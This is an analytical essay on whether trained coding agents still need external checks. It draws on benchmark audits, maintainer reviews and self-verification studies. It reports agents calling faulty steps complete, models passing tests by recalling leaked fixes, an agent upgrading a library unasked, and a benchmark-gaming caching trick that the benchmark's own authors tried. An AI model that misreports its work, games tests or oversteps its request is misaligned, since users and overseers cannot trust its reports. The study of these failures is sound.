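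Tests written beforehand also miss expectations that users haven't stated. As the Qwen team observes, people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. This matters little for a leap-year function, whose rules are fixed and public, but it matters a great deal for a new billing system.

Teams that keep an acceptance check should benefit more from tests that the model never trained on, such as the separate suite that raised the correct share from 83% to 94%. But when developers use failures from that suite to train the next model, the suite becomes another training test, its f starts to rise, and someone has to write a new suite.

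## What agentic coding benchmarks show about reliability

Premise 4 is that gains from training carry over to real work. Agentic coding benchmarks are the main public evidence for it, because they give coding agents tasks from real software projects. Scores have risen very fast, but each score depends on one set of tasks and one way of checking the results. Agents do considerably worse when researchers apply a stricter check, assign longer tasks, or count only the tasks an agent completes on every attempt.

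### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench turns old bug reports into tasks for AI. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task is built from a bug report, called an issue, and the change that the project's maintainers accepted in response. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem.

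One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that a function for solving equations such as x⁵ = a in modular arithmetic, where only remainders count, missed the solution x = 0. For example, zero solves x⁵ = 289 with a modulus of 17, because 289 is 17 × 17 and leaves no remainder. The agent sees this report and SymPy's code, but not the tests that will grade its patch.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two sets of tests that the benchmark runs on each patch. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and pass with the original human fix, so they check that the patch fixes the bug. The second set contains tests that passed before the fix and should still pass, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

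A score of 80% normally means that an agent's first patch passed the verifier, which is the project's tests, on 80% of the tasks (pass@1). Those tests cover only part of what a maintainer would care about. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original change touched, and Brand and Denain cite research in which running the whole suite showed that some model-written patches had broken other features.

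The tasks are also easier and clearer than much real work. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase could fix about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and most were left out, many because the request was unclear or the tests were unfair. This filtering makes the benchmark fairer to the models, but it removes the vague requests that premise 4 has to cover.

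A model's score also depends on the harness. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% in their own setup and 57.6% in DeepSeek's. A team using a different harness from the benchmark's can't expect the same success rate, even on the same tasks.

### Tests that reject correct code and tests that accept wrong code

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had flaws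 that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the issue. In the SymPy task, for instance, the original change fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug that was described and failed the tests for the other two.

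The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the limit. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, after inspecting 40 that none of five leading systems could solve. OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the 362 tasks it didn't audit.

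Other evidence in the same audit suggests that scores were too high. The fixes are public, and many had entered the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task's fix word for word when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

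The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

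The flaws in the two audits push scores in different directions:

| Flaw | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | correct patches fail over unstated details | too low |
| Missing requirements in the request | correct patches fail tests for features nobody mentioned | too low |
| Misleading request | the agent builds what the request describes and fails | too low |
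| Low-coverage tests | incomplete patches pass | too high |
| Contamination | the model remembers the fix | too high |

Only the last two would mislead someone into dropping a check too early. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, low coverage was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The real share could be higher, because people reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged. An incomplete patch that passes is harder to notice than a correct patch that fails, because it looks like any other success and gives nobody a reason to investigate.

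Models also passed many of the broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from tasks they judged broken. Low-coverage tests could explain about 69 of those. The other 36 or more must have had a different main flaw, and a model might pass them by guessing the project's conventions or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found less contamination here than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

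Models have become much better at this kind of work, even though the final score is a poor guide to how often their patches are right. The pass rate rose by 57 percentage points, and the broken tasks make up at most 34% of the benchmark. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, at least 23 points of the rise would have come from tasks with no known flaw.

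### Passing the tests and passing review

Project maintainers apply a stricter standard than tests. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would accept each one. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

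The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Human review is therefore a noisy verifier that rejects a good deal of acceptable code. To allow for this, the study divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores on average. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

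Some of these patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These quality problems matter less to a user who only needs the program to run, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests accepted faulty code. Claude Opus 4's patches were approved barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its unsuccessful patches had only quality problems, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

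The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The study doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested is also more than a year old. The gap appeared to widen by almost ten points a year, which would count against premise 4, but this estimate is very uncertain. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the gap widened by 4 points a year with a standard error of 12, which is no evidence of a trend.

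An earlier, smaller comparison used longer tasks, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, but none of the 15 patches reviewers examined was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the reviewers estimated that each of those four needed about 26 more minutes of human work. An agent can save much of the effort on a task and still produce code that someone should review before accepting.

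Newer models show a similar gap in refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 284 tasks, including 70 in refactoring. They ran the project's tests and had a language model grade each result against a checklist written by engineers. The checklist included, for instance, whether the agent had merged duplicated code and deleted the old versions. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks on tests alone, but with the checklist the best result was 48.6%, from Claude Opus 4.7.

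Tests are a particularly weak check on refactoring, because code the agent has hardly changed will usually still behave as before. Leftover duplicate code may do no harm at first, but a later change may correct one copy and miss the other. A benchmark can test whether this matters when agents both write and maintain the code, by having them repeatedly modify code they wrote.

### Building on code the agent wrote itself

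*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, with 574 steps in total. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each step starts from the code the agent left in the previous step and allows two to four hours of work. Hidden tests check the new requirements and, in most tasks, the earlier features. An agent solves a task only if it passes every step.

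The benchmark's design avoids several flaws OpenAI found in older benchmarks. The requests and tests come from the same existing material, such as an official language specification, so the tests shouldn't demand anything the agent couldn't have known. The tests also check a program only through its commands or file formats, so the names of internal functions can't affect the result. Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own tests. In a task to speed up a cryptography library, they stored answers to repeated inputs and got a 194-fold speedup on one function, compared with 38-fold for the legitimate reference solution. The benchmark now changes the inputs on every timed call.

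They ran nine models four times on each task. The five strongest did as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved, average run | Tasks solved at least once in four runs | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

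These models are recent, but the table lacks the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. With only 69 tasks, the order at the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%.

The grading is strict, since one failed check anywhere in a chain of hours-long jobs fails the whole task, and the optimisation steps require the agent to beat a reference solution's speed. An agent that scores 18.5% may therefore have done useful work on tasks it failed. Some tasks may also have undiscovered flaws. Every model failed the same 38 of the 69 tasks, and the Qwen team found that the tasks its models never solved were the most likely to be defective. Two rounds of expert review make such flaws less likely here, but experts also reviewed SWE-bench Verified.

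If Opus 5.5 passed each step independently 56.8% of the time, it would complete a chain of the median length, eight steps, about 1% of the time. It solved whole tasks much more often than that because its failures came in clusters. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

This resembles Miranda's chain with recovery, with a 30% chance of going wrong at each step and a 14% chance of getting back on track. The figures mix strong models with weak ones and easy tasks with hard ones, which would make successes and failures cluster even if no error carried over from one step to the next. Zeng and colleagues didn't run a version in which each step starts from correct code, so their results can't show how much of the decline comes from the agent's earlier mistakes and how much from the difficulty of later steps.

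How the agents stopped is more directly relevant to whether external verification can be dropped. Only 12% of the failed steps came near the time limit. In 52% of all failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed specific faults but stopped anyway, usually with about an hour left.

The best model's reports of success are somewhat informative. When Opus 5.5 reported a step complete without reservations, the step failed the hidden tests 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the weakest model, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost uninformative. A team that accepted Opus 5.5's work whenever it reported success would still accept a faulty step about one time in four.

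Agents typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. On a task to build a layout engine for web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden ones. Runs that passed the same steps were more likely to compare their results with something independent, such as the original application. In one migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the program handled two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade, compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and undid the change.

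### Success on every run

An average score doesn't show how success is distributed across tasks. An agent that scores 80% might succeed every time on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest, or it might succeed 80% of the time on every task. It would be safe to leave the agent unchecked only in the first case, and only on tasks it is known to handle.

Pass^k separates the two cases. It is the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k asks for only one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the measure to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark of agents that use tools in conversations, and recommends it for work that an agent must complete unsupervised. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a specialised language for business software, gives the formula. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, then for that task

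pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark averages this over all its tasks. For a task with four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, because six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, and pass^5 is zero. *BC-Bench* leaves out pass@k altogether, on the grounds that success after several retries isn't how its users would work.

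Raghavendra and colleagues ran each agent three times on their tasks. The last column below gives what pass^3 would have been if every task had been equally hard and the runs independent:

| Model | Average run | All three runs | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |
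| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

The agents' results varied far less between runs than independent coin tosses would, so much of their success came from tasks they could do every time. That is encouraging for a team looking for tasks it can stop checking, but one success is weak evidence that a task is among them. When GPT-5.4 passed a task on one run, it passed on both other runs only about 67% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so only 46% of the time. These models date from before May 2026, and their successors may well be more consistent.

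A coding agent's average success rate can be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary between runs. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports five runs of a bug-fixing agent on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro. The agent's success rate averaged 54.0% and varied by only about two points from run to run, yet it solved 70% of the issues at least once. These figures imply that it solved at most half of the issues in all five runs, and that it solved at least a fifth of them in some runs but not others.

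Five runs are also too few to establish high reliability. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time will still pass all five runs 59% of the time. Pass^k also misses any bug that the underlying tests miss. An agent that wrote `leap_b`, the function that gets the year 2100 wrong, on every run would score 100% on the four tests from the earlier example. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents whose failures are "confident, consistent, and silent", and says that most agent benchmarks report only single runs, so they don't measure consistency.

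### Success on work that nobody designed as a test

Benchmark tasks have clear requests and checks prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examines jobs that the company's researchers give to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

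Both rates rose quickly, and the second nearly tripled in seven months, so the gains do carry over to real work, but only partly. On METR's automatically scored tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish jobs that take a person about a week. Inside OpenAI, where the strongest models are available, agents still need help with more than half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counts any human intervention against the agent, and a researcher's request may depend on context the agent doesn't have. But users' requests often depend on such context too.

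The rates also vary widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves models. Both kinds of work are routine for OpenAI's engineers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) adds that the researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop".

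METR's November update also found that models were weakest at judgement. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Premise 4 is therefore better supported for a well-specified upgrade or bug fix than for a request whose requirements the agent has to work out.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure the models' improvement alone. If researchers now delegate harder jobs, the rise understates that improvement. If they have learned which jobs agents do well, some of the rise comes from researchers choosing tasks better. A team could likewise raise its success rate by giving agents only the kinds of work that earlier checks have shown they do reliably.

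## Whether a model can check its own code

According to Premise 5, a trained model will still make some mistakes, but it will catch them itself or they will do too little harm to justify external verification. How many mistakes a model catches depends heavily on how it checks its code.

### What counts as self-verification

A model can reread its code, write and run tests for it, or pass it to a second copy of itself for review. All of these are self-verification, but they bring in different amounts of outside information:

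| Self-check | What the model supplies | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the code | the reading and the verdict | nothing |
| Writing and running tests | the inputs and the expected answers | what the code does when it runs |
| Review by a second copy | the verdict, from the same weights | nothing, though the copy need not see the writer's reasoning |

Suppose a model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year and writes `leap_b`, the function that gets 2100 wrong. If it rereads the code, it will find no error, because the code follows that rule. If it writes a test for 1900, the test will expect True, and `leap_b` will pass. A correct function would fail the same test. A second copy of the model may notice a mistake that the first explained away in its long reasoning, but it has probably learned the same rule about leap years.

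Running the code reveals crashes and endless loops regardless of the model's own assessment, because detecting them requires no expected answer. A reviewing model from a different developer is an external verifier, but it can make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code if both were trained on similar text.

### How much error a self-check leaves

If a model writes wrong code at rate e and its self-check misses a share m of those errors, the remaining error rate is e·m, assuming the model repairs or withholds everything it catches. With an initial error rate of 5%, a self-check that misses 20% of errors leaves 1%, and one that misses 80% leaves 4%. Getting from 5% to 0.1% would require a self-check that misses only 2% of errors.

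A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If each pass misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2) and the misses are independent, two passes reduce the error rate to 0.2%. If every pass misses the same errors, the rate stays at 1% however many times the model checks.

That is why misread requests matter so much. Suppose 4% of a model's programs contain slips, such as a loop that stops one item early, and another 1% follow from misreading the request. The self-check misses a tenth of the slips, but it misses 95% of the misreadings, because the checker misreads the request in the same way. Training then removes most of the slips and none of the misreadings:

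| | Slips | Misreadings | e | Left after the self-check | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 1% | 5% | 1.35% | 0.27 |
| After training | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.00% | 0.67 |

The error rate has fallen by 70%, but the number of errors that reach the user has fallen by only about a quarter, because the errors that have become rarer are the ones the self-check was good at finding. The self-check is no worse than before at finding either kind of error.

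In Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of long chains of requests, agents reported about half of their failed steps as complete. As a rough estimate, that puts m at 0.5 or more for their final reports.

### Rejecting correct answers

A checker that rejects everything has an m of zero but is useless, so m can't be judged alone. GPT-4 came close to rejecting everything in experiments by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), reported in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave it 100 problems from each of four puzzles: Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld, the Game of 24, which asks for an expression that makes 24 from four numbers, and graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours.

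In one arrangement, GPT-4 judged its own answer and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound verifier judged the answers and told GPT-4 only when one was wrong. In a third, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, for up to 15 attempts, and stopped when the sound verifier found a correct answer. The last two columns come from separate measurements of GPT-4 as a judge.

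| | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier | Sound verifier, fresh attempts | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted (m) | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-critique cut GPT-4's graph-colouring score from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 accepted only 7% of wrong colourings, but it also rejected nearly all its correct ones and replaced them with worse ones. Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the fewest correct answers. When the checker was never wrong, fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback, so most of the benefit came from checking many guesses accurately.

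GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The case for sound external critics in LLM-Modulo relied partly on results like these and therefore needs newer evidence.

### Judging its own answers and other models'

Later models are much better judges, but mainly of other models' answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 post-trained models solve problems and judge one another's answers. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine sets of problems covered mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but not programming.

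One measure of a verifier's usefulness is its gain, which is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. If a solver is right 70% of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer and half the wrong ones, then 70 of every 85 accepted answers are right. That is about 82%, a gain of about 12 percentage points.

Verification helped least when a model judged its own answers, more when it judged those of another model in its family, and usually most when it judged those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer from models in other families. The more closely a verifier's solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

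Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. The training made the models much better at solving problems and less likely to reject their own correct answers, but it raised m for their own answers, and the gain from self-checking shrank. The models did get better at judging answers from other model families.

This could be a bias towards familiar reasoning, or the models may have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that has survived one check is more likely to survive another by the same model. If the models had already checked their work, the benefit of self-checking is already included in a lower e. Under either explanation, asking a strong reasoning model to recheck its code removes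 few of the remaining errors, and a model from another family is a better reviewer.

It is uncertain whether the same holds for code. The gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, and code is probably more like mathematics. A model checking code can also run it, which none of these verifiers did.

### The tests that agents write

How much running code helps depends on how good the tests are. In a set of trials from September 2026, coding agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, had to implement the Zstandard compression format from its public specification and were scored on hidden tests. Some agents got no instructions about testing, while others got the name of a testing method or tool, with about 160 runs for each. None of the methods or tools led to much better results than giving no instructions, which itself produced above-average results.

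The agents' tests show why. A Zstandard decoder has to read some data in the reverse of the order the encoder wrote it, and agents often got this wrong. Many then tested their code on palindromes, which are the same in both directions, so the tests passed. Other agents were told to compare separate implementations. In 135 of 160 runs they did some form of this, but never with two complete versions. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same code twice, so both copies had the bug.

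Auditing the finished code had a similar weakness. Agents audited the code in 152 of 160 runs and changed something in 151, but they often repeated the original mistake while auditing. In 42 runs, a separate agent did the audit, much as a second copy of the model might review the code. Those runs scored worse than the rest, though agents may have called for help mainly when the work was already going badly.

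More tests didn't help much either. Agents that had to use Rust's ordinary test framework wrote up to twice as many tests but were correct no more often. The few good results came from tests that reached the difficult code. Agents told to try random inputs mostly generated invalid data, which the program rejected at once. Only ten of 160 runs generated random data with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs.

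These trials covered mainly one program and one model, so the ranking of methods means little. Agents could usually name the risky parts of the format when asked, but they lacked a test that would distinguish a plausible misreading from the correct reading. Writing such tests looks like a skill that training could improve.

### Training a model to judge itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and doesn't directly reward an accurate verdict on it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, added that reward. In their method, RISE, a model solves a mathematics problem and then receives its own solution back with instructions to grade it. The rule that scored the solution also supplies the correct grade, and the model earns a reward if its grade matches. They compared RISE with training on answers alone:

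| Qwen2.5 model | Solved, answers only | Solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, answers only | Correct verdicts, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

After the model was trained on answers alone, its share of correct verdicts was only slightly higher than its share of problems solved. A checker that approved every solution would have scored almost as well, so m may have been close to 1.

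RISE greatly improved the models' verdicts on their own answers, but some of the improvement may come from calling more answers wrong. The smallest model gets 75.6% of the problems wrong, so it could have scored about as well by calling every answer wrong. The largest model would score about 57% that way but scored 69% with RISE, so it had learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

One example in the RISE paper shows an error carrying over from a solution to its check. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model trained on answers alone gave 222 and "verified" it by confirming that 2 and 3 divide it. It missed the factor of 5 both when solving the problem and when checking the answer. The RISE model gave 2220 and checked both the final zero and the sum of the digits.

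*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to code. The model writes a program, writes tests for it, receives the results of running them, and revises the program or the tests. Training rewards the final program, improvements from one version to the next, and the share of the model's tests that a known correct solution passes. The reward for valid tests applies only to the part of the output where the model writes them. Otherwise, the model could get more reward by writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

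During training, the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, the model solved 34.8% with its first program and 38.7% after 25 rounds of testing and revision. Reinforcement learning without the testing loop reached 32.8%. On CodeContests, a similar benchmark, the figures were 33.6% with 25 rounds and 21.0% without the loop. Revision didn't break any program that was already correct, a large improvement over GPT-4's self-critique.

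So reinforcement learning can make self-written tests much more useful, as o3's comparisons with its own slower programs also suggest. But revision repaired only 7.5% of the initially wrong programs on LiveCodeBench and 15.7% on CodeContests. These repair rates don't measure m directly, because a model may detect a fault it can't repair. At an 88% rate of valid tests, ten tests would include at least one wrong one 72% of the time if errors were independent, so the model has to judge whether the program or the test is at fault. A valid test may also be too easy to expose the bug.

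Jin and colleagues needed known correct solutions to train this skill, but once trained, the model works without them. This moves external verification into training, much as in the argument for dropping checks.

### Reading code without running it

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate models to judge programs by reading them, which would be useful where running the code is slow or difficult. For each contest problem, a judge saw two to five programs, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and was rewarded for choosing that one.

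The best judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half the tests. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, it chose correctly 66.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored 32%. The 66.8% figure is more relevant to a team thinking of dropping its checks, because training tends to remove the obvious failures and leave programs that are nearly right.

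Judges also chose among 16 programs that another model had written for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A random choice solved 15.6% of the problems, the best judge's choice solved 24.8%, and a choice based on running the tests solved 26.2%. Reading the code therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement over a random choice that running the tests gave. But for the other 74% of problems, none of the 16 programs was right, and a judge trained to choose the best program still chose one. Someone deciding whether to accept code needs a judge that can reject all of them.

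### Using disagreement to decide what to check

A model that can't repair all its errors may still help locate them. Suppose 50 of a team's 1,000 programs are wrong, and the model flags 200 programs, including 35 of the wrong ones. If the team checks those 200 and accepts the other 800, 15 of the accepted programs are wrong. The error rate among unchecked programs falls from 5% to 1.9%, and the team has to check only a fifth of the programs.

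One possible signal is whether several programs for the same request behave alike. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence, I, as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs for the same input. Let E be the probability that one program's output is wrong. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is at most E + E. So

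I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2

If two programs differ 20% of the time, at least 10% of their outputs are wrong. The rate of disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because programs that all make the same mistakes never differ, however often they are wrong.

They tested this with 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two older sets of short Python tasks, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between programs flagged 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and 66% on HumanEval. It raised no false alarms, which the inequality guarantees when each input has only one correct output. Real requests often allow more than one. If nobody has said how to order search results, for example, two correct programs can return them in different orders. A warning would still be useful there because it identifies something to ask the user.

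Agreement was much weaker evidence. On MBPP, the average error was 30% over all tasks and 19% on tasks where the programs never disagreed. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 11% and 5%. A team that accepted code whenever its model's programs agreed would accept a lot of wrong code, though flaws in the tasks may account for some of the 19% error on MBPP.

Sampling more programs exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty 81%. With ten programs, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2, which makes the programs less varied, cut the share exposed from about 80% to 54%. Reinforcement learning also often makes a model's outputs less varied, so it may weaken this signal while making the code better.

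### Confidence and calibration

A team could also ask the model how likely its program is to be correct. That works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the programs it rates 90% likely to be correct are correct.

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't encourage calibration, because a wrong program earns nothing whether the model presents it with confidence or with doubt. A different reward can. Let the model state a probability c, let y be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, and subtract (c − y)² from the reward. If the true chance of passing is p, the average penalty is

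p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. The model then does best by reporting its true chance of success. RISE is a partial step in this direction, since it rewards correct verdicts, but a model can earn that reward by naming the likelier verdict without learning how likely it is.

The effect of ordinary RLVR on calibration is less clear. Lu and colleagues found that m rose after reasoning training, which suggests overconfidence in the model's own wrong answers, though they measured verdicts and not stated probabilities. The large gains from RISE suggest that a direct reward can at least partly correct the problem.

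The effects are clearer when a model's confidence is itself the reward. Developers would like to train models this way because they could use problems without known answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a small Qwen3 model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts at a mathematics problem. At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model's answers kept becoming more consistent while its accuracy collapsed.

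They explain this by showing that such rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. In their analysis, a complete update changes the probability p of the majority answer to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 55% rises to 77%, 90% and 96% over three updates, whether it is right or wrong. Real training steps are smaller but go the same way. A model that wrote `leap_b` in 55% of its attempts would learn to write it almost every time, and it would become more certain that it was right.

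In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for certainty. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct in only three cases and strengthened the original preference in the other 22. They also tried five rewards of this kind with many settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided this failure, apparently because it changed the model less.

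Asking the model to check its answers worked better. He and colleagues had two small models judge their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and used the verdicts as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate for a while as the models found wrong answers that passed their own checks, but accuracy then recovered and the models kept improving. Countdown's only requirement, though, is a target number, and checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. A coding request can be misread in many more ways.

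During the collapse, the fall in accuracy was visible only by comparison with the known correct answers, not in the model's own signal. A team that uses a model's confidence to decide which programs to check has the same problem, so it needs to check some of the programs the model is most confident about.

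## Formal proof as a training signal and as a final check

Premise 5 compares the harm from a model's remaining errors with the cost of checking for them. People who expect checks to disappear assume errors will become rare. Others also expect checking to cost less, because models can learn to write proofs along with code. Programmers would then check generated code more strictly at little extra cost.

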